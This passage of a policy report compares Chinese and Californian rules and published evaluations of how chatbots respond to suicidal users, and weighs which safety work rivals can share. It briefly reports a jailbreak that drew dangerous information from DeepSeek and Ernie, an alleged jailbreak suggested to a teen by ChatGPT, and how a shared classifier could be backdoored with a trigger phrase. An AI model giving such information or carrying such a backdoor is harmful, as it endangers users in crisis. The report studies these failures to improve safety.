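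Bessent could therefore promise China a common standard on suicidal users but have no way to make California follow it. It is easier to imagine California working with China directly. The state has signed nonbinding climate agreements with Chinese ministries and provinces, and officials from its Office of Suicide Prevention could compare reporting methods with Chinese regulators without waiting for a federal law, though they might still want the State Department's approval.

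### What an earlier comparison found

Siddiqui and colleagues conducted the most systematic study of where Chinese and American AI policies overlap. In April 2024, they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, standards, company white papers and papers describing new models. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method involved. Their categories came mainly from an archive of AI policies at Georgetown University.

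Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject and discussed any disagreements. Strong overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding a subject in the same way. Moderate meant some agreement with key differences, and weak meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. They did not formally measure how often their grades matched.

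Overlap was strong on two risks: users not getting enough information about an AI system, and systems not working reliably. It was also strong on two approaches to governance, using AI to improve safety and bringing different groups together to discuss it. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, robustness and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. It was also moderate on model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing and watermarking. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap, but overlap was also weak on several governance approaches, including liability, risk assessments and disclosure of information.

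The study's eight risk categories did not include minors, self-harm or emotional dependence, so it offers at most hints about whether the two countries agree on user protection. It found strong overlap on informing users, which fits the rules in both countries requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It found weak overlap on liability, which fits the contrast between private lawsuits in California and enforcement by regulators in China.

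The evidence is also out of date for this purpose. All the documents predate both SB 243 and the Interim Measures. The paper left out state and city policies, naming California as an example, so it would have excluded SB 243 anyway. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, above all from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. In 2024 the paper found only limited Chinese concern about AI's power to persuade people, but two years later China had a national rule against emotional manipulation by chatbots.

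The weak score for privacy deserves some caution because the paper, by its own account, may have missed agreement in neighboring areas of law, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law, on which the Interim Measures rely. Still, the chatbot rules suggest that the score was about right, since both countries want to keep intimate conversations confidential but disagree about who should be denied access to them.

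### What a shared standard could contain

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two countries discuss technical standards for commercial product safety and keep national security out of those discussions. They suggest using existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, partly because AI companies in both countries increasingly sell abroad. They had reliability and adversarial testing in mind, but a standard for how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users would also be a technical standard for commercial product safety.

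Chinese and American rules already agree on enough for a modest joint standard. Under both, a chatbot should not encourage suicide, should direct a user who states a suicide plan to help, should make clear that it is software, and should remind young users to take breaks. A joint standard could make the first two duties measurable, for example by listing statements that should count as a clear intention to die. Neither law specifies how direct a statement has to be. "I won't be here on Monday" could be a farewell or a travel plan, and companies in both countries have to decide how the chatbot should respond.

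Contact with parents could become a second common element once Adam's Law applies, but the two sides would have to agree on a time limit and on what to do when a minor's home isn't safe. They could also record their answers separately and compare them. Requiring a human to take over the conversation would go beyond both Chinese and California law, and China has already considered and dropped that idea.

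A shared standard would probably have to leave out dependence among adults, because American courts might not allow rules on it, and would certainly have to leave out political content. It could require companies to protect crisis records without settling when police may see them, but that would not address the most serious American objection to China's system.

The remaining difficulty is that the two sets of rules apply differently across borders. China's rules don't cover apps that Chinese companies offer abroad, and Latham & Watkins think they are unlikely to cover providers based outside China either. California's law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, wherever the company is based. MiniMax therefore has to follow Chinese rules for Xingye in China and California's law for Talkie in California, and its engineers may know more than either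 government about how the two sets of duties fit together. But a Californian family that won a lawsuit against a company in Shanghai could struggle to collect the money, and a common technical standard wouldn't change that unless Chinese regulators were willing to enforce it on exported apps.

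## How chatbots respond to suicidal users, and what tests in both countries found

The rules in China and California require companies to help users who announce a suicide plan, but companies must work out how their software can recognize these users and what it should reply. Companies in both countries face much the same engineering problem. How much they could help each other depends on how much progress each side has made, and there is far more published evidence about American chatbots than Chinese ones.

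### From a written policy to a reply

A company first needs a written policy on what its chatbot should do at each level of risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a range that runs from self-harm without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead, to active thoughts, a plan, preparation and an attempt. People can move in either direction along this range within one conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company uses guides it calls "taxonomies" to train and evaluate its models. These guides describe the features of sensitive conversations and give good and bad replies.

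To detect suicidal users, many companies run a classifier alongside the chatbot. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the classifier in its Claude app scans active conversations, and that a banner offering human help appears when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. Anthropic set it to flag fiction about suicide too, since a user may present their own plan as a story.

A classifier for suicide risk can raise a false alarm or miss someone in danger. A crude one could flag "I'm dying of embarrassment", an example from Tech Policy Press, but miss "the kids will be better off with their aunt". In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight widely used models on 1,308 cases and found that they struggled with indirect messages like the second one.

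Models that miss fewer suicidal users usually raise more false alarms. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) compares openly available models' judgments with clinicians' labels. For active, ongoing suicidal thoughts, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B found only 56 percent of the cases, but 88 percent of its alarms were right. The larger Qwen2.5-32B found 96 percent of the cases, but 73 percent of its alarms were right.

False alarms make up a much larger share of all alarms when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with a million weekly users would have 1,500 at risk. If its classifier caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who aren't, so about seven out of eight alarms would be false.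 Engineers could make the classifier stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others but catches 60 percent of those at risk. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms and 900 correct ones, but miss 600 people at risk instead of 150.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. An unnecessary banner briefly irritates the user, but ten thousand unnecessary calls to parents would frighten many families and reveal private conversations. This is a serious problem for both China's requirement to contact guardians and California's new requirement to alert parents.

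Developers also have to train the chatbot's reply. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its better replies. Anthropic bases its rewards on people's preferences and on its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies and rate the model's attempts. A refusal is easy to train but often wrong, because a user who has just disclosed a suicide plan may feel abandoned. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that a skilled clinician accepts a patient's pain while gently questioning the patient's belief that she is a burden. Models tend to be bad at questioning such beliefs, because people usually give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

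The reply or banner should then direct the user to human help. Anthropic gets its helpline details from ThroughLine, a company whose network covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic says in its written protocol that the services shown depend on the user's location. But a phone number is rather minimal help. Clinicians prefer to write a safety plan with the patient, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, in which a direct introduction from one care provider to the next worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

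### Bringing in a person and estimating age

When Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed company policies in February 2026, they knew of no company that connected a suicidal user directly to a human helper or called the police. That may have changed, since by August Just Security reported that OpenAI could alert a linked parent and, in rare cases, the police. Companies have good reasons to hesitate. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear being hospitalized against their will, and a police visit can be dangerous, particularly for minority groups.

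Parental alerts also require the company to know that the user is a child. Anthropic allows only adults to use its app and asks them to confirm their age when they sign up. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables the account if the user turns out to be a minor. In December 2025 the company was also developing a classifier to detect less obvious signs that a user is a minor.

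An age classifier works much like one for distress. It learns from examples to estimate the likelihood that a child wrote a conversation, perhaps from mentions of homework or a teacher, and the company chooses how high that estimate must be before the system acts. A 25-year-old mistaken for a child may have to show an identity document to get his adult account back, and if a 15-year-old is treated as an adult, her parents will never get an alert, however well the distress classifier works. Many clues are also specific to one country. A worried Chinese teenager may write about the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam, but a classifier trained only on American teenagers' conversations would make little use of that clue.

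### Long conversations

A chatbot that responds well to a single message may respond badly to the same message after a two-hour conversation. Its replies depend on everything said earlier, so if it has spent two hours agreeing with a user who feels hopeless, it is likely to agree again.

In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models scored almost the same on single messages but differed widely in longer conversations. When a single message showed a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately 97.2 percent of the time and the newer Opus 4.5 98.6 percent. In conversations with several exchanges, the rates were 56 percent and 86 percent. Anthropic also had both models continue real conversations from the middle, some of which an earlier Claude model had handled badly. Opus 4.1 got back on course 36 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 91 percent.

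Danger can also build up across separate conversations, so that no single one looks alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and consults them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe replies improved by 50 percent in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026.

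These are the newest figures OpenAI has published on the subject, but they are hard to interpret because the company gave the improvements without the underlying rates. A 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent. OpenAI last published absolute scores in October 2025, when its automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 complied with company policy in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. That 91 percent can't be compared with Anthropic's 86 percent because each company wrote its own test.

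Outsiders have found much less published material from Chinese developers. Saltz and Leibowicz found no mention of self-harm in DeepSeek's terms of use, but DeepSeek was the only Chinese company in their survey, so the finding can't be extended to ByteDance or Alibaba. Chinese government files may also contain a great deal of documentation, because companion services have to submit their safety assessments to provincial regulators.

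### Tests of DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie

In the summer of 2025, American chatbots did badly in several independent tests. In a study in Psychiatric Services, ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions about suicide 78 percent of the time, according to 404 Media. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses dangerous, according to PBS. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

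The best-known evidence for the impression that Chinese chatbots are safer comes from the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and is usually critical of Chinese AI. Its researcher Alex Colville put eleven questions to DeepSeek, Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, in Chinese and in English. The questions began innocently, became steadily more worrying, and included a jailbreak that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested to Adam Raine. All three chatbots quickly urged Colville to talk to a real person and gave hotline numbers, and none encouraged the suicidal thoughts. But a trick that failed in Chinese worked in English on DeepSeek and Ernie, which gave detailed dangerous information followed by warnings.

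Colville didn't put the same questions to ChatGPT. The American half of the comparison came from the Raine family's lawsuit, which concerned months of conversation with an earlier model. Colville's claim in *Secure Engagements* that the Chinese chatbots "consistently outperform ChatGPT" is therefore too strong. Thorbecke, in *The AI suicide problem knows no borders*, got similarly careful answers from DeepSeek but called the experiment "purely anecdotal". Thorbecke also warned that the absence of Chinese cases like Raine's may reflect China's controlled media more than how its chatbots behave.

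Tests that asked models from both countries the same questions show a much smaller difference. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek scored 0.60 out of 1 on high-risk disclosures, behind Claude at 0.88 and Gemini at 0.67 but ahead of ChatGPT, which scored below 0.5. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) simulated users who resist emotional support. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 had the highest average safety rating of four general-purpose models, at 4.32, followed by Claude 4.6 at 4.08, Doubao at 3.82 and GPT-4o at 3.50. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to OpenAI's newer models.

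### The largest direct comparison

The best evidence comes from a more recent study, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on 718 simulated crisis conversations. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training and testing models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, edited a checklist of what a good reply should contain. Three AI models then graded every reply and decided by majority vote whether it met each checklist item. On a sample, this panel agreed with the clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. Each tested model's score is the percentage of the checklist it satisfied, with more weight on the items the clinician thought important.

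| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 88.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8 Max | 77.6 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.4 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 73.4 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.6 |
| Z.AI (China) | GLM-5 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 69.2 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.9 |
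| Meta (US) | Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2 |

A developer's country is a very weak predictor of how well its model will respond to suicidal users. Meta made both the best and the worst model tested. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.AI scored between 71.2 and 73.6, too close to separate statistically. All the conversations were in English and the checklists assumed American crisis services, so the Chinese models did this well outside their home market. The results also don't support the fear that Chinese companies remove safeguards when they copy American models, at least for ordinary crisis replies. Rein and colleagues didn't test how easily a user could trick the models.

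Meta's lead is partly due to the length of its replies. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist. It fell to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. Rein and colleagues think the adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in despair may not read 747 words.

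All the models recognized a crisis more reliably than they acted on it. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model had fully recognized the danger, its final reply left out at least one step toward help that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. But the researchers read 200 of those conversations and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help, though in about a fifth of those with several exchanges, the route appeared early and was missing from the last reply. The weakest area was safety disclaimers, where the median model met only 8.3 percent of the items, though the clinicians gave these little weight. The next weakest was calming the user down, where the median model met 46 percent of the items and the best one met 74.6 percent.

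The researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 returned a completely blank reply in 7.5 percent of attempts through the service they used. The blanks came in 34.2 percent of conversations where the user was growing more agitated but only 0.8 percent of those where the user was planning suicide, so the filter behind them seems to have reacted more to anger than to danger. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the intermediary service had installed the filter, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. Fable 5.1 returned blanks in only 1.7 percent of attempts and so scored higher overall, although its replies were slightly worse in the conversations that both versions answered.

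### Companion apps do much worse

Companion chatbots are also part of the problem. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared them with general assistants in 960 simulated conversations of 20 exchanges each. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They had a model play six people of different ages, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. They then counted the chatbots' harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact.

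Between 85 and 93 percent of conversations with Character.AI contained at least five instances of harmful behavior, depending on the character. The figure was 77 percent for Replika, another American companion app. Among general assistants, it was 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 17 percent for GPT-5.5, 36 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83 percent for Grok 4.3, which was in the same range as the companion apps. Character.AI's characters also became less likely to recognize the full danger once the user had a plan.

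OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only judge in this test, and the outside experts reviewed the definitions of harm but did not check its verdicts. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be unreliable. But bias in the judge is unlikely to explain a gap between 10 and 93 percent, and the model it rated safest came from one of OpenAI's competitors.

Neither this test nor Rein's included a Chinese companion app, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Talkie, Xingye and Maoxiang are the Chinese products most like those that did worst. We can infer little about them from a good score for Qwen or DeepSeek, because a company can turn a careful model into a dangerous companion by instructing it to stay in character and keep the user talking. Researchers could test Talkie in English without Chinese cooperation, but testing Xingye properly would require Mandarin speakers and clinicians who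 know how Chinese teenagers talk about suicide.

### Chinese research built on hotline calls

Chinese hospitals have a large set of real crisis calls that trained staff have assessed. The American developers' published work mostly lacks such data. More than 100,000 people die by suicide in China each year, according to *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, and hotlines don't have enough trained staff, so researchers have studied whether AI could help sort the calls.

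*Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 Chinese and Western models on 540 calls from 2023, averaging 33 minutes each, to a Hangzhou hotline that serves the whole country. Hotline staff had recorded whether each caller was depressed, had suicidal thoughts, had a suicide plan, and needed urgent intervention. The researchers transcribed the calls, removed identifying details, and asked the models the same four questions. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are real, and has a maximum of 1.

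The best model scores were 0.907 for urgent risk, 0.880 for suicidal thoughts, 0.779 for a suicide plan and 0.709 for depressed mood. Two trained operators read the same transcripts. The best models matched or beat them on plans and urgent risk but did worse on mood and suicidal thoughts. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

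The same model would score below 0.907 on a public chatbot. Half the calls in the test were high-risk by design, whereas only a tiny fraction of chatbot users are, so the model would produce far more false alarms for each correct one. After the researchers trained a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 520 other calls, it outperformed much larger models on mood and suicidal thoughts. This result is more practical because a hospital could run a model that small on its own computers, without sending calls to a technology company.

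Chinese researchers have also analyzed speech directly. Deng and colleagues suspect the models judged mood badly because text loses the caller's tone of voice, and *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) works from the speech itself. This approach could become useful to American companies as more people talk to chatbots aloud. A Beijing study, *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech*, has 1,494 recordings with labels from later follow-up, which let researchers check predictions against what happened afterward instead of against another expert's opinion.

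But most of this Chinese work is about detecting risk, and less of it covers what a chatbot should say after it detects risk. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) is an exception, and it uses an AI model as the judge. American researchers have also studied crisis-counseling records, so China's advantage is one of degree.

### What each side could learn

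The Americans' clearest advantage is their published methods. A Chinese company could learn from how OpenAI carries warning signs from one conversation to the next, or from Anthropic's test of whether a model can recover after a bad start. It could also use the clinician-written half of *DistressBench* that Rein and colleagues are releasing. The leading Chinese models already write decent crisis replies about as well as most American ones, so their developers would not need to learn the basics.

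China's hotline research is useful to Americans mainly for detecting suicide risk. China's most valuable knowledge may be newer and concern what happens after a company contacts a guardian. If Chinese regulators know how often those calls reach someone and whether teenagers stop confiding in the app afterward, Californian officials would have good reason to ask them before companies in California start alerting parents. Nobody has published this data, so it's possible that no one in China has collected it.

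### What does not transfer between languages

A Chinese company that translated an American list of warning signs could soon find itself flagging harmless complaints and missing real warnings. Chinese speakers use the word for "die" in many everyday complaints, such as 累死了 (literally "tired to death"), which just means exhausted. But 想不开 (literally "unable to think it open") can mean that someone is considering suicide, although it contains no word for death or harm. Mexican Spanish presents a similar problem. *EMPATH* (2026), a test for emotional-support chatbots in that language, was created partly because its indirect expressions of distress differ so much from English ones.

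Detection may still transfer between languages better than this suggests. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that extracted signs of suicide risk from Chinese speech transcripts and described them in English or Chinese. On one of two tasks, classifiers trained on the English descriptions did better. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), translating transcripts into English before classifying them also gave useful results. Modern models can probably preserve much of the meaning across languages, including idioms, while a keyword list can't and a small classifier trained in one language may not. However, the Beijing researchers warn against assuming that their system would work directly in other languages, because the way people express distress and seek help in their recordings is specific to China.

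Hotline numbers are the easiest part of a reply to adapt, since a chatbot can look up the right one by location. The Chinese chatbots Colville tested gave both American and Chinese numbers. The advice around the number is harder to adapt. An American reply may reassure a user that the call is confidential or suggest a service for gay and transgender teenagers, but the local hotline may work differently and the service may not exist. Asking about access to dangerous means is standard clinical practice, but an American clinician will think first of guns, which few Chinese households have.

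Family involvement is probably the hardest part for the two countries to share. China's mental health law gives relatives a large role in treatment decisions, and the Interim Measures likewise direct the company to contact a guardian. An American counselor might encourage a teenager to choose a trusted adult, such as a teacher or an aunt. A company whose chatbot is trained to give the American answer could be breaking Chinese rules if it never contacts the guardian.

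The Singapore test offers one way to deal with this. Liao and colleagues kept a common set of definitions of harmful and helpful behavior but gave the six characters local family backgrounds and language that could include Mandarin, Malay, Tamil or Singlish. Chinese and American clinicians could likewise share definitions but use separate conversations. They should expect to disagree about some of the replies. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, even though they were all working from the same company's policy.

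## Which parts of the work can be shared without strengthening a rival

Whether work on user protection is safe to share depends on which part of it the two sides exchange. An American hospital could help a Chinese company protect its users by sending it a two-page guide to answering suicidal teenagers, which would give away almost nothing. If the hospital also sent the records of 100,000 conversations with such teenagers, it could expose the teenagers to blackmail and help the company train an AI companion that is harder to leave.

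### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state runs when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety:

1. The work advances the capability frontier, which is the limit of what the best models anywhere can do.
2. It helps the rival more than it helps the state itself.
3. It exposes sensitive information about other technology that matters to national security.
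4. It gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

The first risk comes from capability side effects, where a method meant to make a model safer also makes it more capable. For example, training a model on people's preferences makes it more careful, but also more useful. A state may dislike that even if both sides gain equally, because it would rather have the new capability to itself. The third risk might arise if researchers wanted to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Both they and their foreign partners would need to know that infrastructure in detail.

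Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research against these risks. They found verification and protocols less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, but didn't conclude that rivals should avoid the last two altogether.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Inspectors only confirm or refute the claim, so they rarely learn how to build a better model. But an inspector who visits a data center to count chips will also see how the owners guard it. For user protection, the most useful kind of verification would be an audit whose results an outsider can confirm. American and Chinese companies could then test their own chatbots and exchange only the scores, without having to trust each other's figures.

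Infrastructure, such as computers and software, is harder to share because it has so many uses. A computing cluster meant for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Testing software is less of a problem. Britain's AI safety institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have published theirs, and Bucknall and colleagues think such general tools probably don't expose sensitive information.

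Evaluations of dangerous skills are difficult to share with a rival. To find out how much a model could help a hacker, testers try to get its best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. But testing whether a model produces false or biased content requires no secrets or techniques of this kind. Testing how it answers a suicidal user is much more like this than like a hacking test, so work on user protection may avoid most of the problem.

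### Why protocols are easier to share

Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Bucknall and colleagues rate them well mainly because they codify what all the parties already know, so nobody has to invent a technique, reveal a secret or open a model to the other side. The parties can also agree on an outcome and let each country choose its method. For example, a protocol might require that a user who states a suicide plan gets a working local crisis number in the next reply, without specifying the software.

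The protocols that Bucknall and colleagues suggest include a shared definition of an AI incident, which would let two countries compare their figures while each kept its own reports. For chatbots, officials would have to decide whether an incident means a death, a suicide attempt, or a dangerous reply that harmed nobody. If China counted only deaths and California counted every dangerous reply, California's figures would look far worse even if the chatbots were identical.

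The danger with protocols is mostly political. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that this has let Chinese organizations justify imposing standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on foreign companies in China, after largely pushing those standards through themselves. They consider this the exception and say the most influential standards bodies still work well. A standard for age checks could attract similar maneuvering, since a rule requiring every chatbot to check identity numbers would benefit companies that already do.

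A protocol is safe to share because it contains little that is new, but for the same reason neither country will learn much from it. One side learns something only when the other knows more, which is also when relative gains appear. Crisis guidelines largely avoid this problem because what a rival learns from them is clinical.

### The test applied to seven items

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate user protection, but their test works for it with one change. Their third risk, which concerns national security, must also cover chatbot users' private information, because a foreign intelligence service could exploit it. The table applies the test to seven things the two countries might exchange.

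| Item | Capability frontier | Rival's relative gain | Sensitive information | Chance to do harm | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response guidelines | Very low | Low | Very low | Very low | Share. They mostly describe clinical practice. |
| Definition of an incident | None | None | Low | Very low | Share. Each country keeps its own reports. |
| Test questions | Very low | Low | Low | Some | Share part. Developers can train on questions they have seen. |
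| Trained classifiers | Low | Some | Some | Some | Share only those fit for open release. Others may leak private messages. |
| Real conversations | Some | High | High | High | Don't share. They expose users and help build more engaging companions. |
| Age-estimation methods | Low | Low | Some | Some | Share methods and error rates, but not faces or chat logs. |
| User-level alerts | None | Low | High | High | Don't share between governments. They identify people in crisis. |

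The main problem with sharing test questions is cheating, because a developer that trains its model on them can get a high score from a chatbot that still fails real users. The two sides could publish some questions and keep the rest for checking, much as Rein and colleagues are releasing only part of *DistressBench*. Questions that contain jailbreaks need more care because an attacker could use them.

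Sharing a classifier is riskier than sharing the guideline behind it. The recipient can't easily see what the classifier has learned, so a hostile developer could train it to ignore distress whenever a message contains a particular phrase. The company that shares it also takes a risk, because outsiders can sometimes recover pieces of a model's training data, which here may include a teenager's private messages. Police could also adapt the classifier to detect political anger.

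Sharing real conversations is risky in every one of these ways. It is safer to send the software to whoever holds the conversations. A hospital in Hangzhou, for example, could run an American classifier on its own hotline calls and send back only the error rates. Deng and colleagues have already done something similar by publishing how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models performed on such calls, so American developers can learn from the results without hearing the calls.

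Companies can safely tell each other how they estimate users' ages and how often their method mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. Sharing the exact clues the method relies on is riskier, since children who knew them would soon learn to avoid them.

The two countries could exchange warnings that a product is failing as incident reports, because these warnings don't need to name anyone. They don't need to exchange alerts about individual users, even though such an alert could save a life. An American teenager who announces a suicide plan on Talkie needs a crisis service near her, and MiniMax can direct her to one without telling a Chinese official or another company.

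### When a state gains by sharing

A simple inequality can combine these considerations. A state gains by sharing an item when:

H + E > C + (w × R)

H is the state's benefit from fewer harms, and E is the value of what it gets in exchange. C is the cost of sharing, including staff time, legal advice and the risk of a leak. R is the rival's relative gain, and w is the weight the state puts on it. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, used a similar formula in 1988 to explain why states turn down deals that would benefit them. He expected the weight to be higher between long-standing adversaries and on security issues, and lower on issues of economic welfare. By that reasoning, the rivalry between the United States and China raises w, but a subject like child safety should lower it.

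Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis guideline has H = 3, E = 2, C = 1 and R = 2. A government that counts its rival's relative gain as heavily as its own benefits has w = 1. It shares the guideline because H + E is 5 and C + wR is only 3. An official who agreed on every other number but set w at 3 would refuse, because C + wR would then be 7.

Sharing a dataset of real conversations might bring larger benefits, say an H of 4 and an E of 3, but it would also have a higher cost, say 5, and give the rival a relative gain of 6. With a w of 1, the benefits total 7 and the cost plus the weighted relative gain totals 11, so the government keeps the data. It would share only if w were below one third, as it might be towards a close ally. If the danger of a leak raised the cost to 8, sharing would be a bad idea even with a w of 0.

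Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a method that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The safety gain is more than twelve times the capability gain, so an American official could consider each percentage point of Chinese capability twelve times as important as a point of Chinese safety and still decide to share the method.

But Sheehan was discussing dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, where a safer Chinese model protects Americans too. A Chinese chatbot that responds better to suicidal users protects mainly those users. If one in twenty of them lived in the United States and Washington counted only those, the 25 percent would be worth 1.25 percent to it, less than the 2 percent it gave away. Washington could also care about users elsewhere, but someone arguing from national interest can't assume that it does.

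User protection work can still be shared under this calculation, mostly because its capability side effects are usually far smaller than 2 percent. A list of warning signs has practically none. But a method for tracking a user's mood across months of conversations would have larger ones, because it would also improve the chatbot's memory for everything else.

### Trade secrets and published safeguards

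A company may refuse to share even if its government approves, because it also competes with companies in its own country. A developer with unusually good parental controls can use them to win customers, so it has little reason to give them to anyone.

AI companies keep some parts of this work secret and publish others. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their chatbots should respond to suicidal users, and California's SB 243 makes companies publish details of their suicide protocols, which a Chinese competitor can read for free. Companies say much less about their training data or the confidence threshold at which a classifier raises an alarm. A company facing a lawsuit over a user's death also has a good reason not to share documents about its failures.

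Some companies even give their classifiers away. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which both check for content related to suicide and self-harm. Qwen3Guard works in 119 languages and dialects. It also has a category for politically sensitive topics, which an American company would presumably want to ignore.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, sorts messages using a policy that a company writes in ordinary language. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. But the model lets a company with little data turn a well-written guideline into a usable classifier, so sharing the guideline may help a rival more than it seems to.

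Rival companies also exchange unpublished methods for combating child sexual abuse. The *Annual transparency report 2025* describes how they do this through the Tech Coalition, an industry group with 60 members. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok have seats on its board. In 2025, 340 experts from 53 companies took part in its knowledge-sharing groups, including one on checking ages with participants from 24 companies. Another group, which included leading AI companies, wrote a common template for reporting AI-generated abuse images, with fields for the prompt and the output. A shared format for chatbot incidents would require something similar.

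In one project, the group helped a member in the Asia-Pacific region build a classifier that detects adults grooming children in Korean. Another member's private models translated English conversations into Korean. The project labeled 50,000 conversations and more than four million lines of text. Early results were promising, but the developers still found cultural nuances hard to capture. A Chinese-English project on self-harm would face similar translation problems and far more suspicion about who held the data.

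These companies compete fiercely for users, but none wants a reputation for letting adults abuse children on its service. A scandal at one can also bring new laws for all. Both reasons to share also apply to chatbots that encourage suicide, though companies may be slower to share in that case because the fault is more likely to be their own.

### Existing exchanges and Chinese-owned companies

The largest exchange of this kind involves hashes of child-abuse images. A hash is a number that software calculates from an image. A company can compare the hash of each new upload with a list of hashes of known images, so it can find those images without receiving copies of them.

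The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs one of the main lists. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had joined voluntarily, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

That review protects against the fourth of Bucknall's risks. Without it, a hostile participant could add the hash of a protest photograph and trick other companies into deleting the photograph. The lists pose little of the other three risks, because they contain nothing about how to build AI and reveal almost nothing about the companies that use them.

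Chinese-owned companies do take part. According to TikTok's *Protecting teens online*, the company uses Microsoft's and Google's detection software and has built hash databases with its partners. In September 2019, TikTok joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child-abuse images online. Tencent's WeChat is also a member, although membership alone doesn't show that WeChat checks images against the charity's list. In 2019, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that WeChat was using the same technique, image fingerprints, to censor pictures in users' chats (TechNode, 2019).

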